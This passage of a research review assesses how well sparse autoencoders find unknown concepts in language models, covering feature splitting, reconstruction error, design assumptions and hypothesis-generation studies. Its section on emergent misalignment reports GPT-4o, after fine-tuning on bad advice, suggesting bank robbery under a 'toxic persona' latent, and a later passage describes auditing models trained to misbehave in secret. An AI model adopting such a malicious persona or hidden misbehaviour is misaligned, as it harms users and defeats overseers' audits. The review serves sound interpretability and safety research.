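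Dictionaries with similar directions can still describe the same text differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.81 between the directions of matched latents in TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. But of the latents active on an input in either of two SAEs, only 40% were active in both. Letting latents take negative values raised this overlap to 63%. A more powerful encoder gave the best reconstruction but lowered the overlap to 38%. The overlap matters more for discovery than the similarity of directions, because an investigator looks for latents whose firing predicts an outcome.

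Comparing seeds can still help to check a lead. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, many latents had descriptions that scored well, but few of those latents reappeared with another seed. A latent that reappears is therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned, but an investigator who keeps only such latents will also discard some rare concepts.

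### The cost of five pieces

When a concept is split across several latents, a tester can use labelled examples to find which latents to combine. The 20-latent probes for harmful intent may have combined latents in this way. Nobody has labels for an unknown concept, so an investigator usually examines latents one at a time.

Suppose that a concept is present in 10% of texts and that five latents each fire on a different fifth of those texts. A probe that uses all five detects the concept perfectly. Each latent alone fires on 2% of texts. If a latent fires on a share $q$ of all texts, and only on texts with a concept whose share is $p$, its correlation with the concept is

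$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.43.$$

If the outcome depends on the concept and not on which piece is present, each latent's correlation with the outcome is 0.43 times the concept's own. The data needed to detect a correlation grow with one over its square, so a test on one piece needs $1/r^2 \approx 5.4$ times as much data. For $m$ equal pieces, the factor is

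$$\frac{m-p}{1-p},$$

which is close to $m$ when the concept is rare. Eleven equal pieces of a rare concept would require about eleven times the data.

In a set of 10,000 headlines, 1,000 would contain the concept. Suppose the concept raises a headline's chance of being popular from 40% to 45%. A latent for the whole concept would show a gap of 5 percentage points, about three times the typical chance variation. A latent for one piece would show a gap of 4.6 points, but because that piece appears in only 200 headlines, the gap would be 1.3 times the typical chance variation.

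In a large search, having five chances to notice a concept split into five pieces helps the investigator little. Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 latents, and the investigator sets the threshold so that the chance of any false lead is 5%. With enough data to find a latent for the whole concept 80% of the time, each piece has about a 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the five passes is about 6%. The same dictionary would have received a perfect score on a labelled test that allowed five latents.

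For a given number of pieces that don't overlap, equal pieces are the worst case. If one latent covers half of the concept, a test on it needs only 2.1 times the data. An investigator can also try to group latents without labels. Templeton and colleagues found that latents with similar directions usually had related meanings. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still. Grouping neighbours would therefore collect latents for parts of San Francisco, but an investigator couldn't tell from the directions which neighbours to leave out.

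An easier precaution is to search dictionaries of several widths, since one dictionary may have a single latent for a concept that another splits across several. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for any task. Doubling the number of latents searched from 10,000 to 20,000 requires only about 5% more data to keep the same protection against false leads.

Splitting can also help. If the outcome depends on only one of the five pieces, a latent for the whole concept needs 5.4 times as much data as a latent for that piece. A narrow latent may also be easier to recognise, since "athletes who retire without warning" is easier to picture than "unexpectedness" and, given the *AxBench* results, probably easier for an automatic description to capture. An investigator who found the athlete latent might think of surprise in general and label all the headlines for it, but one who tested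 only the narrow hypothesis would confirm a real effect in 2% of headlines and miss the other 8%.

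## What the unexplained reconstruction error can hide

When an SAE splits or absorbs a concept, its reconstruction can still contain the information about that concept. Other concepts may be missing from the reconstruction because they lie in its error. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained may be missing far more or far less than 20% of the model's concepts.

### Variance is not a count of concepts

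Researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. "Explained variance" is one minus this number.

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation on a fraction $p$ of tokens, at right angles to everything else. Leaving it out adds $p(1-p)$ to an SAE's average squared error, or about $p$ if the concept is rare. Suppose also that the activations have a total variance of 20, as they would if about 20 such concepts were present at a time.

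| What the SAE leaves out | Variance lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One concept present on one token in a million | 0.000001 | 5 parts in 100 million |
| 100,000 such concepts | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| One concept present on one token in ten | 0.09 | 0.45% |

Leaving out 100,000 rare concepts adds about as much reconstruction error as leaving out one common concept. An SAE that would otherwise explain 80% of the variance would still explain 79.5% without them, even though about one token in ten would contain a missing concept. A similar problem appeared in one synthetic study, where SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the known features.

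Variance is also a poor guide to what matters for the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a model in which the highest-variance direction at one location had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. In another experiment, researchers replaced a component that held only 6–7% of the variance of one concept's vector with the matching component from a second concept. The second concept then appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector instead.

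Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can also preserve different concepts. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* with a two-dimensional example in which one reconstruction distorts the first coordinate and the other distorts the second by the same amount. Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that penalises changes in what linear probes can read from the reconstruction. Across three runs, these SAEs distorted the probes' predictions 10.6–11.4% less than ordinary SAEs with almost the same reconstruction error.

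A few unusual tokens can also dominate the reconstruction error. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error. The activation vectors on these tokens are ten to a hundred times longer than on any others. And a low error doesn't imply that an SAE has found anything the model learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs on a small model and on an untrained copy of it, and the SAEs explained about the same share of variance in both.

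### How much of the error is predictable

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used the term "dark matter" for features too rare for any practical dictionary to resolve. Other researchers now use the term for all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. As the calculation shows, very rare features could be numerous and still make up little of that variance.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, made the most detailed study of the error. They used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from general text. On 150,000 of these they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation:

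$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + \text{remainder}$$

They then tested the map on the other 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the error vector, depending on the SAE, which they summarise as about half. A separate linear fit predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70–95% of the variation between tokens, which they summarise as over 90%.

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths. The tokens on which a small SAE had a large error were mostly the tokens on which a larger one did too. As width grew, the predictable part of the error shrank. At a fixed L0, the remainder, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they studied. In some other layers it fell somewhat. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the curve

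$$\mathrm{FVU}(F) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317},$$

where $F$ is the number of latents. The formula gives about 31% unexplained variance at 16,384 latents and 22% at a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the widths they measured.

To explain these results, they suggest that the error has three sources:

- features for which the SAE has no latent
- dense structure in the activations, which no small set of directions can represent
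- mistakes that the SAE itself introduces when it estimates which latents should fire and how strongly

They attribute the predictable part of the error mostly to missing features and dense structure, and the rest mostly to the SAE's own mistakes. That would explain why only the predictable part shrinks as wider SAEs learn more features. To test whether their method can separate these sources, they used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations, removed some latents and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of dense structure and introduced mistakes correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. However, the method did not work as expected when they built the artificial activations from random vectors, so it depends on real activations resembling an SAE's reconstructions.

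An SAE's error can be predictable even when no concept is missing. If an SAE rebuilt every activation $x$ in the right direction but 10% too short, the error would be $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable and contains no missing concept. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas shrinkage alone would give 1.

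These results are weak evidence of how many rare concepts an SAE misses. In the earlier example, an SAE that explains 80% of the variance has an average squared error of 4, and the 100,000 missing concepts account for 0.1 of it, or 2.5%. They could all be in the predictable part of the error or all in the remainder without changing the reported percentages much. The remainder could also stay roughly constant whether the dictionary is gaining many rare concepts or none.

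Later work on clinical text supports the idea that the linearly predictable part of the error contains features the SAE missed. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the analysis and found that the error of their medical SAEs was less linearly predictable than that of general SAEs. The general SAEs had left out linear structure that the medical SAEs could learn.

### Concepts that an SAE's design rules out

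More latents or more data will not help an SAE capture a concept whose form doesn't suit it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type of encoder can respond only to regions of certain shapes, so using one assumes that concepts occupy such regions.

| Type of SAE | Where a latent fires | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the others |
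| TopK | Where its score is among the $K$ highest | Concepts lie at different angles and need equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Distance separates the concepts |

JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, is a ReLU encoder in which each latent fires only above a learned threshold. SpaDE is a new design by Hindupur and colleagues.

To test the first assumption, they made clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. A flat boundary can separate a cluster far from the origin from the rest, but one that includes a cluster near the origin also includes others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster, but none scored above 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did only moderately well on both, while SpaDE reached 1 on both. A language model's concept of mild criticism could resemble an inner cluster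 if the model represents harsher criticism further out in the same direction. A ReLU latent that fires on mild criticism would then also fire on harsh criticism, and its strongest examples, which people usually read first, would all be harsh.

A second experiment tested concepts that need several dimensions. Earlier research found, for instance, that some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when $K$ was larger than the number of dimensions it occupied. With a $K$ of 32, they would reconstruct the first three clusters well and the last two badly. The other designs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

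The same problems appeared, less starkly, in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the best latents for different parts of speech were most accurate at different levels of sparsity, so no single level suited them all. SpaDE's best latents detected every part of speech perfectly. This is good evidence that the type of SAE affects which concepts someone can find, but Hindupur and colleagues built the clusters to violate particular assumptions and designed SpaDE to handle such clusters. They also studied only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be sarcastic, legal and French at once. Nobody knows what share of a large model's concepts violates each assumption.

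Misses caused by a dictionary's design are systematic. Suppose that two dictionaries each lack 30% of a model's concepts. If each misses concepts independently at random, only about 9% are missing from both, and training a second dictionary is a good way to fill the gaps. But if their shared design rules those concepts out, both lack the same 30%. The seed comparisons in the previous section can't detect this, because two SAEs of one type can agree closely and still miss the same concepts. A second dictionary is more informative if it makes different assumptions, so adding SpaDE to a ReLU dictionary would help more than adding a JumpReLU one.

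### Concepts lost without any error

An SAE can accurately reconstruct a concept that needs several dimensions while someone reading one latent at a time misses it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They studied concepts that vary continuously, including temperature, colour and the year. All five types spread each concept over many more latents than it has dimensions. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure in any of the five types.

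Tests on known concepts can miss the problem too. Anthropic notes that any one value of a multidimensional feature still has its own direction. A probe for "Tuesday" can therefore succeed, and a latent for Tuesday may exist, without anyone noticing that the model arranges the days of the week in a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover such concepts without labels by grouping latents according to when they fire. They fitted a statistical model that estimates whether one latent in each pair makes the other more or less likely to fire, after allowing for how often each fires overall. Both kinds of link are useful because latents for neighbouring values tend to fire together and latents for distant values exclude each other. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked much less well.

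The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that the researchers had not identified before, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Here an SAE helped to find an unanticipated concept that no single latent expressed. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things and blur the groups.

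### Searching the error itself

A defender of SAEs can reply that the error may contain few concepts worth finding, since some of it could be noise or dense structure that no one could put into words. In an experiment described in the survey, which fits this view, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2's activations. According to their fitted curves, making the SAE ten times wider lowers the width-dependent part of the error by about 9% for noise, compared with 45% for GPT-2. A noise-like component in real activations would therefore produce a floor like the one Engels and colleagues estimated.

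However, the unpredictable remainder has some structure. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the remainder. The latents for the remainder were only about 5 percentage points less interpretable than those for the predictable part. Adding either part back to the reconstruction also improved the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to the size of that part. But the remainder could have structure because the first SAE makes the same mistakes repeatedly, and adding it back would help by correcting them. Neither result shows that the remainder contains undiscovered concepts.

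A tester can check whether the reconstruction loses a known concept by comparing linear probes on the activation $x$ and on the reconstruction, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful requests. A good probe score on the error alone does not show such a loss. If the error were $0.1x$, the reconstruction would be $0.9x$, and any concept that a linear probe can find in $x$ could be found in both.

To look for unknown concepts, an investigator can train a second SAE on what the first one failed to reconstruct. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They first trained an SAE for the model Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web pages. Then, for each of three kinds of text, they trained a second SAE on the first one's errors. Each second SAE had only 1,024 latents, about five of which were active per token.

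| Text | Variance explained by the first SAE | With the second SAE added |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

The combined reconstructions also interfered less with the model's predictions, and performance on general text barely changed. Much of the error on these texts was therefore structure that a few sparse latents could capture, rather than noise. Adding 1,024 new latents directly to the old SAE explained as much of the variance in the UN debates as training on the error did. These are gains in reconstruction, and the new latents may not correspond to concepts a person could name.

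For a more decisive test, an investigator would describe the new latents, label fresh text for the described concepts, and check that the latents detect them and that intervening on their directions changes the model's behaviour as expected. Running the same search on a model with random weights would show how many convincing descriptions appear even when the model has learned no concepts. If many concepts survived these checks, the error would contain concepts that the first dictionary missed. If none did, that would be evidence only that the error lacks concepts that are common enough for the second SAE to learn and that fit its assumptions. Searching the same error with another type of SAE would test for some of the others.

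An investigator could also start by reading passages with unusually high reconstruction error, because, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), inputs unlike a model's usual data often have larger errors. This search is more likely to find an unfamiliar kind of text than a single missing concept. In the earlier example, a missing concept raises the squared error on its tokens only from about 4 to 5, which is easy to overlook if the error varies widely between tokens.

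## What discovery needs from a dictionary

Peng and colleagues' argument for discovery requires a dictionary that suggests some concepts worth testing, even if it is incomplete, and a test that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Labelling the texts afresh usually provides that test. How much the dictionary can leave out depends on how many different answers would satisfy the investigator.

### Why errors cost less in discovery

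An investigator looking for unknown concepts uses a latent only to get an idea, which they can then test by relabelling. A misleading latent therefore leads to one failed test. But when an investigator uses a latent for detection, every case the latent misses is an error in the result.

The methods that beat SAEs on known concepts can't propose new ones, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept and a prompt has to name it. Peng and colleagues explain why these methods win at probing and steering. An SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the activation it approximates, which puts an SAE probe at a disadvantage. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a prompt steers them well. Neither explanation implies that SAEs are bad at proposing concepts.

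A latent that fires on only a third of a concept's cases can still be useful to an investigator looking for ideas, if nearly everything it fires on contains the concept. If a latent fires on every case but also on much else, the investigator can't tell which concept to consider. To judge a dictionary fairly, we should also compare it against what the investigator would have thought of without it, not against a complete list of concepts.

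Some of the resulting ideas would have been hard to guess. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model. Latents showed that the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". In another project, latents showed that people choosing between two model responses often preferred toxic ones. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that Grok 4, a model from xAI, states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. Anyone who has heard such a finding can check it without an SAE.

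### What relabelling cannot restore

Relabelling removes bad hypotheses from a list but doesn't add new ones. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to economics, describes training an SAE on outside text as the step that generates the hypotheses. The hypotheses are therefore fixed before the researcher looks at the data.

A missing concept can also distort the results for concepts that the search did find. Suppose that a concept without a latent raises a headline's chance of being popular by 20 percentage points, and that it appears in half of the headlines about animals but in only a tenth of the others. Headlines about animals will then be 8 points more likely to be popular than the others, even if animals have no effect. Relabelling would confirm this gap, because it is real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that animals cause it.

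Researchers can guard against this when they know which other factors might matter. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects latents that predict an outcome after allowing for such factors. But researchers have to name the factors, so they can't allow for a concept they don't know about.

Peng and colleagues don't take up this objection. Their section on alternative views considers two others, neither of which concerns what happens when the concept that answers the question has no latent. The first is that the most important problems involve known concepts. They reply that many fields have important questions about unknown ones. They accept the second, that their distinction is too sharp because SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts.

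### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, provide the main evidence that SAEs can produce good leads. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from texts with a known outcome and has three steps:

1. Train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on embeddings of the texts.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave only a chosen number of them, usually 20.
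3. Show a language model ten texts on which a latent fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this to get three descriptions, and keep the one that best separates strong from weak firing on further texts.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to three collections of texts. The first contained pairs of headlines for the same article, shown to readers at random by the website Upworthy to see which drew more clicks. The others were restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress from 2005 to 2007 with the speaker's party. A second language model then judged whether each of the 20 descriptions applied to texts that the search had not used. Movva and colleagues put all 20 descriptions in one regression and counted how many predicted the outcome after correcting for the number of tests.

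The HypotheSAEs paper compares its method with three others. BERTopic sorts texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, then uses a language model to describe the network's units. HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
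| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Many of the hypotheses also added to earlier research. A well-known study of the speeches had identified 300 phrases that mark a speaker as Republican or Democrat. Movva and colleagues asked for 100 hypotheses instead of 20, and 33 of them predicted the speaker's party. When they controlled for the 300 phrases, 28 of the 33 still did. For headlines, they controlled for five hypotheses from a previous study that also used language models, and all 15 of their own remained significant.

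HypotheSAEs found that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks, which Peng and colleagues use as their example of an unknown concept. This finding was less distinctive, because NLParam also proposed "an element of surprise". The SAE's advantage on headlines was that it produced more hypotheses, including ones about video, embarrassment, and confrontations with offensive behaviour.

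The 45 successes out of 60 show how often a lead holds up, but not how many of the concepts that affect clicks are on the list. To test how many known concepts the method could find, Movva and colleagues used Wikipedia articles that people had sorted into detailed categories. They marked an article as positive if it belonged to any of the five most frequent categories, then checked whether the method could identify those categories. It identified two exactly. For the other three it was too narrow or too broad, proposing New York State highways, for example, when the category covered roads across the north-eastern United States. The average F1 score between its hypotheses and the true categories was 0.58 with five categories and 0.47 with 15. BERTopic, the best alternative, scored 0.48 and 0.40.

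So a method whose leads prove correct three-quarters of the time recovered two answers out of five exactly. The test also used the most common categories, which a dictionary is most likely to cover.

### How closely a latent must match its concept

Movva and colleagues also prove a result that connects a latent's quality to the value of its lead. Let $Z$ be 1 for a text on which the latent fires, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 for a text that contains the described concept, and let $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score measures how well the concept predicts the outcome:

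$$S(\hat{Z}) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0]\,\big|$$

$S(Z)$ is the same measure for the latent. The two scores can't differ by more than

$$\delta = \frac{1-m}{\min\{\Pr(\hat{Z}=0),\ \Pr(Z=0)\}},$$

where $m$ is the smaller of two shares: the latent's sensitivity, and the share of the texts on which it fires that really contain the concept. If the match is close, $\delta$ is small, and a latent that predicts the outcome well leads to a concept that does too.

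The same inequality, applied in the opposite direction, limits what a search can miss. Mentions of surprise had a separation score of 0.16. Suppose they occur in 10% of headlines and their latent fires on nothing else. The inequality then guarantees that the latent will show a difference in clicks only if its sensitivity is above about 86%. Below that, the latent for a concept that matters could in principle appear irrelevant.

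This is a worst case because the inequality allows for missed cases that differ from the others, as they may when a narrower latent has absorbed them. In the earlier headline example, the missed cases were no different from the others, so a latent with 70% sensitivity showed almost the full effect.

The proof also suggests a way to measure how much information a search has lost. An investigator can predict the outcome from the full embeddings, then from all the latents, then from the relabelled concepts. If the latents predict much worse than the embeddings, the dictionary has lost something relevant. If accuracy drops at the last step, the investigator has selected too few latents or described them badly. A drop doesn't identify what is missing, and some of it may be a pattern that nobody could put into words.

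### Tracing the internal steps of a language model

Texts with a known outcome are a favourable case, since many different concepts could count as a discovery. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder task, explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular outputs. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents across all layers. It is related to the SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of some of the model's components from their input instead of reconstructing one activation.

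For each prompt, they draw a graph of which latents contributed to the output and how they affected one another. Part of the graph consists of uninterpretable "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or activating groups of latents in the real model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

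Interventions test the findings in this work, as relabelling does for headlines. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise in the rhyming couplet, but changed their minds after seeing which latents were active at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latent there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In one such experiment, steering changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break. They say their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but note that they had not recorded their guesses in advance.

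They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They don't know whether the transcoder lacked the right latents for the other half or the model didn't plan those poems.

Outsiders can't settle the matter on the same system because both the model and the tools are proprietary, as *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) notes. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and six public transcoders. Latents that anticipated the rhyme were no more common at the line break than elsewhere. This could have meant that the transcoders lacked those latents, so Jacopin ran a second test without transcoders, replacing everything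 the model had computed at the line break with what it computed for a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. These small models therefore don't seem to keep a plan at that position, whatever their dictionaries contain, though Claude 3.5 Haiku may still do so.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI used an SAE to investigate a safety problem whose cause was unclear. Researchers had already found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice. After being trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

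The training data were about cars and the resulting behaviour was about crime, so neither description explained the link. Wang and colleagues looked for one in three steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary training text.
2. They ran the original and the retrained models on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased most.
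3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that made its answers most malicious without making more than 10% of them incoherent.

The latent with the strongest effect, named "toxic persona", ranked tenth by increase in activity. Activating it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. It was active in every emergently misaligned model examined.

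In this case, the dictionary contained a concept that explained why the effects of the training had spread so far. One strong lead that steering could confirm was enough, so the dictionary did not have to contain every relevant concept. The investigators also started with a known behaviour and an automatic grader that could detect it, so only the cause was unknown.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes included references to a "bad boy persona". This independent evidence makes the persona explanation more convincing, but it also means that someone could have thought of that explanation without an SAE.

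Wang and colleagues suggest using such latents as an early warning, since the toxic persona latent sometimes indicated misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. The discovered concept would then be a known one, and its latent would have to meet all the requirements of detection. A model that became harmful through a different concept, one with no latent, might not trigger the warning.

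### One lead out of a hundred

A simple calculation shows why the same dictionary can be good for one search and bad for another. Suppose that 100 concepts would each be a useful lead, that the dictionary covers 10% of such concepts, and that it misses them independently. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{100} \approx 99.997\%.$$

The chance of finding any particular concept is still 10%. On average the investigator finds ten of the 100 and can't tell from those ten that another 90 exist.

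The first figure depends heavily on the assumption that the dictionary covers each concept independently. Suppose instead that the concepts fall into equal groups, and that the dictionary covers all or none of the concepts in each group. With $k$ groups, the chance of at least one lead is $1 - 0.9^k$.

| Number of groups | Concepts in each | Chance of at least one lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.997% |
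| 20 | 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 20 | 41% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% |

In every row, coverage is 10% and the investigator has a 10% chance of finding any particular concept. In the last row, the investigator has a 10% chance of finding all 100 concepts and otherwise finds none.

Misses are likely correlated in practice, because the useful answers to a single question tend to share properties. If they are all rare, for example, or all absent from the SAE's training text, the dictionary may lack most of them. Nobody has measured how strong the correlation is, so we don't know which row is most realistic.

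The chance of a discovery also depends on how many useful leads exist. Assuming a hundred may be reasonable for headlines, where many things attract clicks. But if only three concepts could explain why a model misbehaves, and the dictionary has a 10% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 27%, even if the dictionary misses them independently.

A concept can still be missed even if the dictionary covers it. Suppose that half of the covered concepts have an accurate description, and half of those have an effect strong enough to pass the statistical test. The chance of finding a particular concept then falls from 10% to 2.5%. With 100 independent concepts, though, the chance of finding at least one is still 92%.

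An explanation that needs several specific concepts is more demanding than either kind of search. If it needs five, and the dictionary has a 76% chance of covering each, all five will be present only about a quarter of the time, so explanations can fail often even when a dictionary contains most concepts. At 10% coverage, all five would be present once in 100,000 attempts. Lindsey and colleagues also gained insight from about a quarter of their prompts, but this is a coincidence. Their failures had other causes too, so 76% is not an estimate of their transcoder's coverage.

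### How complete interpretability has to be

These calculations bear on the disagreement between Marks and Nanda. Nanda called discovering unanticipated concepts promising, but "a weaker claim alone" than the original hope of a complete decomposition. Nanda also thought most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery and hypothesis generation, and leaned towards making these the field's central focus.

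Marks had never relied on a complete decomposition. Marks thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful", and that it isn't clear an exhaustive and accurate version would add much. Marks was content to treat SAEs as an elaborate clustering method with some connection to the model's mechanisms, but conceded that people who had hoped to list everything in a model had good reason to be disappointed.

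Another participant in the exchange also compared SAEs to clustering, but doubted that they generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs did better than the methods they tested on text with a measured outcome. The doubt remains for explaining a model's behaviour, because in the emergent misalignment case the model's written reasoning pointed to the same explanation as the SAE.

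Marks's argument is strongest when an investigator could use any of several leads, because a rough dictionary will probably contain one, and weaker when the investigator needs a particular concept. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and expected more from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data separate the unwanted reasoning from the rest. The example was the classifier that predicts professions from biographies and relies on gender. Someone can inspect its latents and remove those for gender without labelled data that distinguish gender from profession. This use is also demanding, because part of the bias will remain if the person overlooks a gender latent or the dictionary lacks one. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on that task.

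Since then, the two companies' interpretability teams have moved away from the goal of complete decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a model can tell that someone is testing it, in which simple activation steering had worked better than more complex methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate orientations within the field.

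Anthropic's interpretability team still studies latents, and in May 2026 it published preliminary work on predicting which of them will steer a model's behaviour. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, from fully understanding models by decomposing them to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One of its tasks is to investigate why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

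Giving up on a complete decomposition doesn't make a rough dictionary good enough for such work. An investigation into one incident has few correct answers, so it is closer to explaining a poem than to finding out what makes headlines popular. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important computations in audits for hidden problems, and that finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

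## Testing discovery with planted and held-out concepts

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring the more often the same search finds something that is there. Experimenters can measure this by planting concepts or behaviours, hiding them from the searcher, and counting the share found, called the discovery rate. Because the experimenters know what they planted, they can score the search even though the searcher doesn't know what to look for.

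In the simplest version of this test, experimenters build artificial activations from features they chose. In a more realistic version, they train an SAE on real data with one class of examples left out. In the most realistic version, they train a language model to behave badly in secret and ask investigators to work out what is wrong with it.

### Artificial activations with 3,200 features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a true feature. They made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 features. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so every SAE had the right size and sparsity. To measure recovery, they compared each feature's direction with that of the most similar latent.

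In the more realistic of two set-ups, the most common features were present in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If they were exactly the most frequent ones, the rarest recovered feature was present in about one activation in 1,100 for TopK and about one in 35 for the others.

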